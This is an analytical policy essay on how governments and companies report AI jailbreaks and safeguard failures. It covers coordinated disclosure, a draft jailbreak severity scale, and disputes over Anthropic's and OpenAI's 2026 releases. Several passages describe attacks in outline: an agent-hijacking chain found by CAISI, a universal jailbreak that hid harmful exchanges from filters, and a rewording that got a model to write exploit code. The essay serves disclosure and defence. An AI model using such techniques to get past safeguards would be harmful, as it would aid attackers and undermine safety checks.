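The phrase "national security threat", which Anthropic's side attributes to officials on June 12, describes a kind of consequence but not the act that would cause it. CAISI gave OpenAI a much better description in 2025, explaining that under certain conditions an attacker could remotely control the computer systems an AI agent could reach during a session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. From that, an engineer can tell which product to examine, which users are exposed and for how long.

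Whether a safeguard has failed also depends on the alleged harm. In the notes it published with the restored Fable 5, Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups. Its classifiers should block everything in the "prohibited" group, such as building ransomware, and in the "high-risk dual use" group, which includes writing exploits and breaking into systems as a hired tester does. They block a large share of "low-risk dual use" requests as a safety margin, and they should let "benign" requests through. Finding a flaw in software counts as high-risk if other widely available models can't easily find it, and as low-risk if they can. So two people can disagree about whether the same answer was a serious failure just because only one of them has checked what other models do.

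That makes the comparison with other models and tools essential, though someone other than the finder can make it. Anthropic made its own after the shutdown, using the material in Amazon's report. If Amazon or the government had made one first, the two sides could have argued on June 12 about results. A good comparison covers ordinary security tools as well as AI models, and it gives dates and versions because it becomes outdated within months.

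Developers need the finder's name mainly to ask questions, but it also helps them assess the warning. A flaw that a hobbyist found in an afternoon is more alarming than one that took a specialist team three months, because others will soon find it too. The name may also reveal that the finder is a competitor or an investor. Without names, a developer that hears that six companies are worried can't tell whether they have found six flaws or have all heard about the same one.

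How fast a developer must act on a flaw depends on who else knows about it. If only the finder has the technique, engineers can take a week to build a fix that doesn't affect legitimate users. If the technique is already on social media, they may have to block a whole category of requests the same evening. If the warning includes the inputs and a rough date, they can also search their logs for anyone who used the technique earlier. Other developers may need the warning too, because some jailbreaks work on several companies' models.

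### Where the template comes from

Software makers and security researchers settled most of this long ago through coordinated disclosure, in which the finder of a flaw tells the maker privately, with enough detail to fix it, before telling anyone else. CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has handled such reports since 1988. Its staff coordinate fixes among the affected companies and help arrange publication afterwards. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe the practice as a bargain in which the finder stays silent for a limited time, traditionally a few months, and in return no company can suppress the finding permanently. The international standard ISO/IEC 29147 sets out how makers should receive reports and publish what they have fixed.

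AI models don't fit the software pattern perfectly. A given version of a program usually either has a flaw or doesn't, whereas a jailbreak works some of the time, and fixing it may make the model worse for honest users. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre and colleagues, March 2025) proposed a report form specifically for AI flaws. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) introduced FLARE-AI, an open-source system that lets anyone file one report and sends it to every organisation that needs it. At its launch in July, only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports.

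CERT/CC is one destination for reports from FLARE-AI. Its experts will review them and, where warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected companies, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. They can also issue a CVE number, an identifier in a public catalogue of flaws. With a shared number, companies would be able to tell whether their warnings concern the same flaw.

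Many developers still have no channel for such reports. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from any disclosure programmes they have. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with screenshots that included redacted evidence of instructions for a chemical weapon, and got only an automatic reply. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but participants must sign confidentiality agreements that forbid outside disclosure without the company's consent. As written, these agreements seem to stop researchers from telling a government, which may then hear about the flaw second-hand and without the jailbreak's inputs. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the agreements to exempt reports to governments and other affected developers. Anthropic's newer, unpaid programme for cyber jailbreaks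 of Fable 5 has no such agreement, and researchers may publish once they have coordinated the timing with the company.

### The 2025 tests

In 2025 two government bodies, CAISI and the AI Security Institute, gave OpenAI and Anthropic usable technical findings from tests the companies had volunteered for.

CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates software and websites for its user, and attacked the released version that July. The team found two previously unknown vulnerabilities. At first they thought OpenAI's other protections made both useless to an attacker. After more work, they combined the vulnerabilities with an attack that hijacks the agent, and the chain succeeded about half the time. They told OpenAI immediately, and OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. If CAISI had reported its first impression, it would have badly understated the danger.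 Testers can also overstate a danger, so a warning should state how far the analysis has gone.

The British institute's work on biological misuse took longer. It began in May and ran through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August, with meetings about once a week. OpenAI gave the institute unreleased safeguards, versions of its models with some protections removed, and its internal policy on what counts as misuse. The institute produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Depending on the report, OpenAI made engineering changes, corrected how it enforced its policies, or retrained classifiers. It then gave the testers new configurations to attack.

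Anthropic shared similar material, including the design of its safeguards, a record of known weaknesses and live classifier scores that showed testers how close each attempt came to success. It was in daily contact with the testers during critical periods. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes one universal jailbreak that disguised harmful exchanges so that the filters missed them. The company rebuilt the architecture of its safeguards to deal with the whole class of jailbreak instead of patching that one method. Its engineers could do this because they had the method itself. Anthropic gives no repair times, so the one-day figure reflects only OpenAI's repair of one pair of conventional software flaws.

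The companies wrote these accounts and chose the examples. Both agencies supported the accounts, at least in outline. NIST, the standards institute that houses CAISI, confirmed that its staff had identified security issues with both developers, and the AI Security Institute welcomed the posts and directed readers to them. Conditions were also unusually good, since the testers had months and deep access, and nobody was threatening to take a product off the market.

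Because the access is voluntary, a developer can also withhold it. Anthropic did not give the British institute its later model Mythos 5.1 before release, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. The institute can still find flaws after release, but Anthropic can no longer fix them before anyone uses the model.

### A draft scale for severity

In June 2026, Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, published a proof that no finite set of guardrails can stop every hostile prompt, according to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* The existence of a jailbreak is therefore unsurprising, and officials and developers need a way to say how bad a particular one is. In early July, Anthropic published the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, a draft of the common scale it had announced with the return of Fable 5. Its general idea comes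 from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams have long used to rate software flaws from 0 to 10.

A reviewer scores a jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What raises the score | What lowers it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Output at the level of a domain expert, or a large saving of time for one, with severe consequences | Existing tools or weaker models give the same help |
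| Breadth | One technique works on many targets, tasks or types of attack | The technique works on a single vulnerability (scores 0) |
| Ease of weaponization | The model does most of the work, on the first or second try | The user needs skilled prompting and many retries |
| Discoverability | The technique is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential (scores 0) |

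Capability gain and ease of weaponization sound alike, but the first concerns expertise in hacking and the second concerns expertise in handling language models. A jailbreak might give a seasoned hacker real help yet require so much delicate prompting that few hackers could use it.

The reviewer adds the four scores and converts the total into a level: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. Its example of a CJS-4 is a publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*).

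Reviewers may raise the calculated level but not lower it. They might raise it because no repair is likely soon, because the jailbreak is more dangerous in combination with another unfixed flaw, or because one output is alarming by itself. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the finding is rated CJS-0. It is unclear from the wording whether a reviewer may still raise that rating.

### The Log4Shell example

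Log4Shell, which became public in December 2021, was a flaw in Log4j, a free logging tool built into many programs. It let attackers run their own code on other people's servers. Anthropic describes a hypothetical jailbreak that gets a model to find this flaw.

Suppose a jailbreak in December 2021 gets a model to find the Log4Shell flaw, which no other tool can find. Capability gain is high because the model has done expert-level work with severe consequences, and the reviewer goes on to the other axes. If the technique finds nothing else, breadth is zero, which lowers the total. The reviewer may still raise the final level, because Anthropic lists a new, hard-to-find critical flaw in widely deployed software as a reason to do so.

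If the same jailbreak were found today, its capability gain would be zero because every scanner detects Log4Shell, and the finding would be rated CJS-0. The reviewer would not go on to the other axes, even if the prompt were widely available online and worked the first time. The model's output would be the same in both cases, but attackers no longer need it.

A score therefore needs a date and a list of the tools in the comparison. The ban on lowering a score makes sense only within a single assessment, because someone who assesses the same jailbreak a year later will start from a new baseline and may well give it a lower score.

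### Scoring the Amazon report

Based on the published facts, Amazon's finding rates CJS-0. In Anthropic's tests, weaker models could do all of the same work, so the capability gain is zero and scoring stops there.

The remaining axes show how much depends on that zero. Breadth is above zero because the technique turned up flaws in several programs, although it produced exploit code only once. Ease of weaponization is middling because the change of wording that got past the safeguards was simple, but the researchers needed several manual steps to turn the output into working scripts. Discoverability is harder to score. Amazon's researchers had the technique within about two days of the release, so others could probably have found it, but the team reported it privately, which counts towards a low score. The dispute then became public, and by the end of June anyone who followed the news knew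 roughly how the technique worked, so the government's action probably raised the score.

If a reviewer gave capability gain even the lowest mark above zero, all of those points would count. In these terms, the two sides disagreed only about capability gain. Officials who believed that the technique unlocked Mythos's full abilities would have scored it high, while Anthropic's tests put it at zero. An official could overturn that zero with a single harmful task that Fable 5 performs under the technique and the weaker models can't, which is what thezvi's proposed experiment is meant to find. Sharing one such result, along with its inputs, would have been a better warning than three conference calls.

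A CJS-0 doesn't mean that the safeguards held. Anthropic lists exploit development as a high-risk activity and says it blocks the automatic generation of exploits, yet in one case Fable 5 produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic calls the whole finding routine defensive work, but that description suits the search for flaws better than the exploit code. Sacks could fairly say that someone had got past the safeguards, and Anthropic could still fairly reply that attackers had gained nothing. Whoever gives a warning should specify whether they are alleging a failed safeguard or a large gain for attackers, because the first may need only a repair, while the second may justify withdrawing the model.

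### Weaknesses of the scale

Anthropic has an interest in low scores. During the calls on June 12, its staff argued that other models could do what Fable 5 had done. Three weeks later, the company published a scale on which that argument, if true, is enough for a low score. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that developers in general benefit from understating severity because they like to boast that their models withstood outside testing. Resilient Cyber compares the arrangement to software vendors scoring their own flaws.

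The ban on lowering a score only partly limits the developer's influence. The developer can't reduce a CJS-3 to a CJS-1 after the score is calculated, but its judgement enters earlier, in the choice of tasks and rival models for the comparison. Barton-Cooper and Gleave still support the scale, for the good reason that outsiders can challenge a score under published criteria but can do little about a private one. They would add appeals to an independent expert and published statistics on how often a company's leaders overrule that expert.

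OWASP, a non-profit known for its rankings of software risks, is developing a broader system called AIVSS, and Resilient Cyber argues for moving the work on jailbreaks there. The newsletter's author helped found AIVSS, as did people from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, so the move would reduce the developers' influence but not remove it.

In November the effort moved to an industry body instead. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reports that the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had proposed a CVSS-style rating system. It grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely resemble three of Anthropic's four axes. The Forum may have built on the July draft or reached similar criteria separately. Either way, the involvement of rival developers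 makes it harder for one company to bend the criteria to suit its own model, though they all still have an interest in low scores.

The moving baseline is a deeper problem. The Frontier Model Forum had already warned in February, in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), that today's advanced capability may become commonplace defensive practice. That is reassuring if defenders improve as fast as attackers. But suppose five developers release equally dangerous models with weak safeguards. Each can say that the other four already offer the same capability, so every jailbreak scores zero, even though the world is plainly more dangerous than before.

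Safeguards vary widely between companies. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research group FAR.AI, led by Adam Gleave, tested four leading models under identical conditions. The safeguards on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, but those on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each broken for under $300. If reviewers treat anything a cheaply jailbroken rival will do as already available, the least careful developer sets the baseline for everyone.

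The scale in 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* gives a jailbreak a higher score if it works on more companies' models, whereas on Anthropic's scale, finding that every company's model has the same weakness may bring the level down to zero. The 0DIN score, out of 10, is 10 × (0.25 × the share of tested vendors affected + 0.15 × the share of tested models affected + 0.3 × flexibility across subjects + 0.3 × dangerousness of the output). A technique that works on every tested model gets 4 points for that alone. One that works on a single model, out of ten models from five vendors, gets 0.65.

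An official deciding whether to pull one model off the market should consider how much the model helps attackers beyond what existing tools offer, because attackers would switch to another model if it were removed. This is the wrong measure for deciding whether the whole industry's safeguards are adequate. A government should therefore tell the developer, as separate findings, what the model did in absolute terms and how much of that an attacker could get elsewhere.

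The scale also covers only cyber misuse, and its axes would need revising before anyone applied them to biological or chemical weapons. An engineer can test exploit code by running it on a spare machine, but nobody can safely test a pathogen recipe that way, so ratings of capability gain would depend much more on expert opinion. Breadth might matter less, since one working recipe could be enough for a catastrophe. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call for similar scales in these areas, where confidentiality agreements also hide the most information.

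Even a fair score doesn't account for where the model is running. Resilient Cyber contrasts a jailbroken customer-service chatbot with a jailbroken agent that controls a company's live systems. The agent could do more damage even if the jailbreak technique is identical. US agencies for years set their deadlines for repairing software flaws largely by CVSS scores, which don't measure whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether attackers can reach the affected machine. CISA, the civilian cyber agency, has since replaced that policy with a decision procedure that takes such facts into account. Officials who made withdrawal automatic at CJS-3 would repeat the mistake of acting on a score without considering those facts.

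## Spoken warnings compared with written ones

A developer that gets a call from an official has to work out whether the official is warning of a risk, requesting a step, demanding one or ordering one. A demand is stronger than a request and usually comes with a deadline or a threat, but unlike an order, it names no legal power. If Anthropic's account of June 12 is right, the 90-minute ultimatum was a demand, and the letter that arrived in the early evening was an order.

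| Act | What an official might say | Legal force | If the developer declines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Your model is helping people break into hospital networks. | None | There is nothing to decline, but the risk remains |
| Request | Please keep it to a few partners for two weeks. | None | In principle, nothing |
| Demand | Take it down by 2:30 or we will act. | None yet | The official may carry out the threat |
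| Order | Under this statute, you need a licence from today. | Binding | Penalties under the statute |

Readers can fairly easily tell whether a written message is a warning, a request or a demand, because an order cites a statute and a letterhead identifies the agency. On the telephone, an official may say only that "we'd be more comfortable if this didn't go out on Friday", which could be any of the three. The listener has to guess whether the caller speaks for the agency, whether the agency could compel a delay, and whether the concern rests on a laboratory result or on something the caller heard in a meeting.

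The penalty for refusing is the hardest part of a spoken warning to judge. An official may leave it unsaid out of courtesy, or because an unspoken threat works without anyone having to defend it. A nervous company may mistake a sincere question for a threat, while a confident one may assume that an ultimatum is open to negotiation.

### The GPT-5.6 request

In June 2026, OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.6, a family of three models. The largest, Sol, was the company's strongest yet at cybersecurity. The White House's science policy office and the office of National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross asked OpenAI to start the release with a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. The request seems to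 have been spoken, since Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*, traces it to conversations with the two offices, and neither account mentions a letter.

On Wednesday, June 24, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the model with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it. Altman told staff about the limited preview the same day. He wrote in a memo on Thursday that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to The Information, which first reported the story. The preview began on Friday. Quartz (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the preview went to 20 partners.

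A source told Axios that the government had stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI's own tests partly support that description. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on one benchmark for exploiting software flaws. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and the building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete working attack on its own. Neither Axios nor OpenAI attributes the request to a particular jailbreak or failed safeguard. The concern seems to have been the model's general ability rather than a particular flaw that OpenAI could fix.

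OpenAI complied, and said publicly that it was starting small at the government's request. It added that such a process should not become the "long-term default", but that it saw compliance as the strongest path to broad availability within weeks. This suggests that OpenAI expected a refusal to delay the release more than the preview would. Less than two weeks earlier, Lutnick had signed the letter that took Anthropic's models off the market, so when he asked whether the government had approved OpenAI's, he didn't need to make a threat.

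Accounts of the government's role in choosing customers differ. Altman's memo used the word "approving". OpenAI's announcement said the partners' participation "has been shared with the government". Its executives told WIRED, in *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*, that the company sends a list and gets feedback, and that they couldn't share details of how the White House decides. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reported that the government had to clear customers first. The difference matters to a customer left off the list, because the government would have a veto only if its approval was required.

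On the same Friday, Lutnick sent the letter that partly restored Mythos 5, writing that Anthropic's work with the government had "yielded significant progress", as quoted in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). So Anthropic, which was under an order, had a written list to check its customers against, while OpenAI, which had agreed to a request, had only feedback.

The Commerce Department's testers then examined GPT-5.6, while OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. On July 7 the company announced that it would put the models on general release two days later. A source told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the administration had approved the release. A White House official disagreed, saying that "No such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide the timing. If OpenAI had received that statement in writing on June 24, Altman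 would have had better grounds for thinking he could decline. Coming two weeks later, it mainly left OpenAI responsible for the delay.

The public evidence suggests this was a request. No one has reported a threat or a deadline, and OpenAI describes its part as voluntary. But Anthropic's experience had shown what might follow a refusal, so OpenAI could reasonably have treated the request as a demand.

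### Policy made by telephone

*AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026), the essay that gave this practice its name, is about calls to the president. It describes how the White House invited the leaders of five AI companies to watch Trump sign an executive order in May, then cancelled about three hours before the ceremony, when some executives were already in the air. David Sacks had telephoned Trump that morning. Frazier and Rozenshtein complain that the government has no reliable process for settling disagreements about AI, so policy depends on whoever spoke to the president last.

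Someone leaked a draft of the order, so outsiders could argue about its clauses, including the one that disclaimed any licensing power. Sacks reportedly passed on a fear that voluntary review would turn into licensing, but outsiders knew his case only from anonymous accounts and could not examine it in the same way.

Trump signed the order on June 2, and by the end of the month critics thought licensing had arrived anyway. Roytburg and Nolan reported that Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, described an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules, and that Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called it a backdoor one. Sacks himself warned on X that the country was departing from its pro-innovation strategy at its peril. In mid-July, Bailey (2026) complained in *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance* that the government had still given no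 official notice of what had triggered the restrictions or why it had lifted them. This complaint is slightly too strong in Anthropic's case, since Lutnick's first letter gave a legal ground, but the government had not officially explained its technical reasons.

There is a reasonable case for informality. The formal framework for testing models did not exist in June, and GPT-5.6 reached the public 13 days after its preview began, which is quick by the standards of formal regulation. Regulators of much older industries also prefer a quiet request to a legal fight, though some of them must put the request in writing.

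### Drug recalls

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can ask a company to recall a product under the regulation 21 CFR 7.45, reproduced in FindLaw's *Food and Drug Administration-requested recall*. The FDA must first determine that the product is already in distribution and presents a risk of illness, injury or gross consumer deception, that the company has not started a recall itself, and that agency action is necessary to protect public health. It then notifies a responsible official at the company by letter or telegram. The FDA may telephone or visit first, but it must follow up with formal written confirmation.

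The written notice must specify the violation, the hazard class (from I, the most dangerous, to III), the recall strategy and other instructions. If an inspector calls about a contaminated heart drug, for example, the firm can stop its lorries within minutes, and its quality-control staff can then use the notice to investigate the violation. The agency may ask the firm for information, and a firm that agrees to the recall may also send information about whether the recall is needed.

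When the FDA requests a recall, its guidance treats the recall as voluntary. But the definition of a recall in the eCFR, the government's online copy of its regulations, covers only products against which the agency would start legal action, such as seizure. A drug company therefore knows that it may refuse and roughly what will happen if it does, whereas OpenAI had to guess at both.

The recall rule would need changes before anyone used it for AI. It sets no deadline for the written confirmation, so a firm could act on a call and wait weeks for the letter. It also requires a settled finding, which officials may not have when they first worry about a model. For such cases, an older FDA manual describes a looser route, in which a firm may start its own recall after the agency notifies it of a problem. Temporarily stopping a model on limited evidence is also easier to justify than recalling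 a product, because a developer can restore the model the same day, while a recall is slow to reverse.

### The FBI's calls to the Democratic National Committee

In September 2015, FBI agent Adrian Hawkins telephoned the Democratic National Committee (DNC), the governing body of the US Democratic Party, to warn that hackers known as the Dukes had compromised at least one of its computers. The switchboard sent the call to the help desk, which passed it to Yared Tamene, a contractor who ran the DNC's IT. *The Perfect Weapon* (Lipton, Sanger and Shane, 2016) reports that Tamene wrote in an internal memo that he had no way of telling the call from a prank. Hawkins didn't visit, though the FBI had an office half a mile away.

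Tamene gave a fuller account under oath in the House Intelligence Committee's *Interview of Yared Tamene Wolde-Yohannes* (2017). Hawkins had asked him to look for a certain kind of web traffic but gave no times or network addresses. Tamene's team searched its logs and found nothing. The calls continued at least monthly. Hawkins was relaying information from other agencies, already several weeks old, and did not mention Russia until November.

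In February 2016 the two men met, and Hawkins handed over four or five strips of paper, stapled together, that listed the times of suspicious activity with the addresses blacked out. The team searched again and still found nothing. On April 28 the team noticed someone opening the password vaults of several users. This was a second group of Russian hackers, unconnected with anything Hawkins had described. Within about two weeks, the security firm CrowdStrike confirmed that both groups were present. The FBI's warnings had been correct since September but had not led anyone to the intruders.

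The warnings didn't reach senior people either. The Democratic National Committee's chairwoman and chief executive told Lipton and colleagues that nobody had informed them of the early reports. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election* says that most of the Obama administration officials interviewed by Senate investigators first learned of the break-in from the news media. The newspaper story that revealed it appeared in June 2016, nine months after Hawkins's first call.

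Congress later focused on who should have talked to whom. CyberScoop's *Intel Committee blasts FBI for not notifying Russian hacking victims* reported that House investigators wanted the FBI's leaders to contact a victim's leaders if the victim is neither willing nor able to act. Senate investigators wanted a clear policy on how to escalate a warning inside the victim's organisation, according to FCW's *Senate's latest Russia report backs new rules for cyber vendors* (2020). Both recommendations are sound, but neither covers what the warning should contain. If the chairwoman had been told only what Tamene was told in September, she would also have had no addresses to search for.

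The case doesn't isolate the effect of giving a warning in speech rather than in writing, because the DNC also had weak monitoring tools and the hackers were skilled. Tamene himself couldn't say whether the tools, the hackers' skill or the FBI's incomplete information mattered most.

### The case for calling

A phone call can deliver a warning sooner than an email, but only because it skips the check by lawyers and superiors that delays written warnings. The time saved is lost if the wrong person answers. Hawkins got through on the first day, yet the committee's top officials didn't hear of the attack for nearly seven months.

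Calls are also harder for an intruder to intercept. If Hawkins had emailed the DNC, the hackers might have seen the message. At his request, Tamene wrote nothing about the matter on the committee's systems and briefed his supervisor only in person or by telephone. But the risk came from using a compromised network, and the two could have avoided it in September by emailing from outside accounts, as they began to do in February. Telephones aren't safe either, as US diplomats learned in 2014 when Russia broadcast a call it had intercepted. The FBI's own rules didn't put secrecy first either. They told agents to notify victims even if this might interfere with another investigation, according to *FBI Victim Notification Procedures ‘Unreliable’ and ‘Incomplete’* (2019) by the privacy group EPIC, which obtained the procedures.

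In a conversation, an engineer can ask which version of the model the official means and get an answer at once, provided the official knows it and is allowed to share it. Hawkins often didn't know, and this problem was common. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found that leads with little detail made it hard for FBI agents to give victims useful notice, as CyberScoop reported. A cabinet secretary who calls a chief executive therefore needs a technical official on the line too.

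The best argument for spoken warnings is candour. An official may be willing to say on the telephone that the evidence is poor but worrying, but unwilling to sign a letter saying so. Similarly, the Senate Intelligence Committee found that senior policymakers were not concerned about Russian interference in the 2016 election until the CIA director, John Brennan, briefed a small group of them orally. The committee also concluded that limiting and delaying the flow of information, though understandable, had constrained the government's response. Caveats can also be lost when a spoken warning is repeated. An official's "maybe 30% sure" can easily become "the government thinks" by the time an engineer hears it.

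### The case for writing

A written record keeps its wording even when memories of the conversation change. In his memo, as Lipton and colleagues quote it, Tamene wrote that Hawkins had told him in November 2015 that the suspicious traffic could be the result of a state-sponsored attack. In a 2017 interview under oath, he remembered Hawkins mentioning Russians but not a state. He also wrote in the memo that he had ignored Hawkins's voicemails in October because he had nothing to report, but in the interview he said that he took the agent's calls and never avoided one. A written text can still be inadequate, as Lutnick's letter of June 12 was, because Anthropic's engineers could not fix anything with it.

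The recipient of a letter can also call the sender, and Congress can question the sender. But written warnings can be forged. In March 2016, John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, received an email that looked like a security warning from Google and told him to change his password. The aide who checked it says he meant to call it illegitimate but typed "legitimate" instead, and the hackers got about 60,000 emails. The campaign acted on this forged warning far faster than the DNC acted on a genuine spoken one. A recipient can trust a call or a letter if it comes through a channel that both sides set up beforehand.

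Spoken warnings go to executives, who must pass them on to the engineers who make the repairs, and a long jailbreak prompt can't be accurately dictated to a chief executive. Under the FDA's recall rules in the eCFR, a company's notice should tell customers to stop using the product, explain what to do with it and, where appropriate, tell them to notify their own customers. The notice can go by letter, preferably marked in bold red type. However, a written warning that is easy to forward to engineers can also reach attackers, so officials cut parts of it. Tamene called the times on Hawkins's strips of paper "hugely helpful", but they produced no results without the addresses.

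Written records also let investigators find out later what happened. The FBI's database of cyber intrusions was so incomplete that the bureau could not determine whether it had notified victims, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Message from the Deputy Inspector General* (2019). The FBI almost never sent its usual advisory letters in national security cases, a wire story on infotel.ca (2019) reported, so the most serious cases had the fewest written records. A drawback of written warnings is that officials who expect an inquiry write defensively or wait until they are certain, which is a good reason to call first and keep the letter short.

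### A call, then written confirmation

A procedure for AI models could combine the two in the same order as the recall rule, with a deadline added. In advance, each developer would give the government a duty contact who can reach an engineer, and someone with the power to withdraw a model, at any hour. The government would give developers a number for checking callers. When an official calls, the contact hangs up and rings back on that number. The official then works through a minimum script:

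1. Name and agency, and whether the caller speaks for the agency.
2. Whether this is a warning, a request or an order, and the legal power behind any order.
3. The model and version, and the harm the agency fears.
4. How sure the agency is, and whether anyone has reproduced the finding.
5. Who else knows.
6. The step the agency wants, for how long, and what it will do if the developer declines.
7. When written confirmation will arrive, and from whom.

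The contact reads the answers back, and both sides note the time. The exchange should take about ten minutes. The script leaves out demands by design. An official who wants to insist has to name the legal power the agency would use or admit that the developer is free to refuse.

The agency confirms the warning in writing within 24 hours. That limit is a judgement, but California and New York hold developers to the same one for their most urgent reports. The confirmation repeats the answers given on the call, corrects anything the caller got wrong, and either includes the inputs and outputs or states that the agency is withholding them. If intruders might be reading the developer's main systems, the agency sends the confirmation through a channel outside them. The developer replies in writing with what it found and did.

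If no confirmation arrives in time, the request lapses and the developer may restore the model. This doesn't apply to orders, which follow their own statutes, and US export rules have a separate provision on oral notice. If the contact doesn't respond, or if repeated warnings produce no result, someone more senior makes the next call, to a more senior contact.

Bailey wants the government to settle who decides, on what evidence, with what notice and with what recourse. This procedure would settle who decides and with what notice, and it would reveal some of the evidence, but it offers no appeal. It would bind officials only if the government adopted it. If a caller won't follow the script, the developer can still email the agency its own note of the call and ask for corrections.

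### An emergency and a rumour

Suppose an official learns at 2 pm that attackers are using a public model to break into a hospital network and will probably succeed by 3 pm. The developer could have verified the caller and heard the script by 2:15. It could then suspend the attackers' accounts if the official can identify them, block the technique if not, or take the model offline if it can do neither. The written step comes afterwards, so it doesn't delay the response.

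The worst risk with a spoken warning is that the caller is an impostor. A competitor or hostile state could use a cloned voice to get a widely used model shut down with one convincing call, so it is worth taking two minutes to ring back, even in an emergency. If the official is genuine but mistaken, the request lapses after a day and users get the model back. It is harder when the agency is right but slow with its paperwork, because the model would return while still dangerous. A more senior official should be able to extend the request once by telephone to prevent this.

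Suppose an official knows only that, according to one source, a foreign group has "found something" in a model. Under the script, the official has to call this an unconfirmed warning and request no action. The developer can search its logs and watch for unusual use, but it has no good reason to withdraw anything. The written confirmation might be only three sentences long, but some officials would rather stay silent than sign it, and the developer would not hear the rumour. For warnings that request no action, it may be enough for the developer to write a dated note of the call and for the official to acknowledge it.

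Hawkins's warnings were close to this kind, and they were correct. The procedure would have let Tamene verify Hawkins's identity on the first day, given the two of them a safe way to exchange emails five months earlier, and brought in senior people on both sides once the monthly calls had produced no result. It would not have supplied the addresses and times that Hawkins left out. Tamene recalled that Hawkins sounded no more alarmed in later calls than he had in September, and Tamene's own concern stayed at four or five out of ten until April. Repetition can also raise concern too much, because five calls about one rumour may sound like five pieces of evidence. Each note should therefore record whether the caller had anything new.

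## When the details are secret

An agency that leaves the model's inputs and outputs out of a warning should tell the developer why. The details may be classified, expose a source, belong to another company, or help an attacker if they leak. "National security" can cover all four reasons, but each has a different remedy. Officials can seldom justify telling the developer nothing, except to protect a source.

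### Why officials withhold details

In the United States, people can read classified information only if they have a security clearance and need the information for their job. Officials who want to warn a developer can therefore either find a cleared reader or write a version without the classified parts. The topics a developer has to block are usually less sensitive than the reasons they are dangerous. A weapons chemist might not be allowed to explain why questions about a certain solvent are alarming, but could still ask a developer to watch for them. If naming the solvent would reveal the secret, the chemist can include a dozen others in the request to hide which one matters.

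Sources are harder to protect. Suppose an informant in a hacking group reports a jailbreak that only four people know. If the developer blocks it the next morning, the group will suspect a leak and will have very few suspects. Clearances limit who reads the report, but the repair itself could expose the informant. The agency may reasonably stay silent for a while, or wait until the developer can include the repair in a routine update that blocks many techniques at once. Meanwhile the group can keep using the jailbreak, so silence becomes harder to defend as the likely harm grows.

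A company that finds a flaw in a rival's model may not want the rival to see its testing methods or its customers' data. Officials can ask the company for permission to pass the report on, or ask it to send the report directly to the rival under a confidentiality agreement. That may take a day or two, but officials can describe the harm in the meantime. In June, Amazon had already given its findings to Anthropic, so officials had no need to withhold them from Anthropic.

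Officials can reasonably keep the details of a risk from the public in case attackers use them, but they should generally share them with the developer, who has to fix the problem. Security researchers routinely give software makers dangerous details under coordinated disclosure. If the developer's own network or staff may be compromised, officials should give the details only to one or two named engineers, away from the company's systems.

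More than one of these reasons may have applied in June. The NSA's analysis of Amazon's findings could have been classified, and the suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos could have come from a confidential source. Officials could still have told Anthropic which parts of the warning were based on Amazon's report and which were based on evidence Anthropic couldn't see. Anthropic's engineers could then have checked the parts based on the report.

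### What the developer can still check

| Remedy | What the developer can verify | What it must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Tear-line report | Whether its own logs and tests match the description | That the missing parts would not change the meaning |
| Cleared staff | The evidence, as far as the agency shows it | For everyone else in the company, the judgement of the few who saw it |
| Supervised demonstration | That the technique works on a target the developer chose | How often it works elsewhere, and who else has it |
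| Neutral expert | The expert's qualifications and the exact conclusion | The evidence, and the expert's independence |
| Blind test | Whether a repair improves the score | That the hidden answers are correct and cover the real danger |

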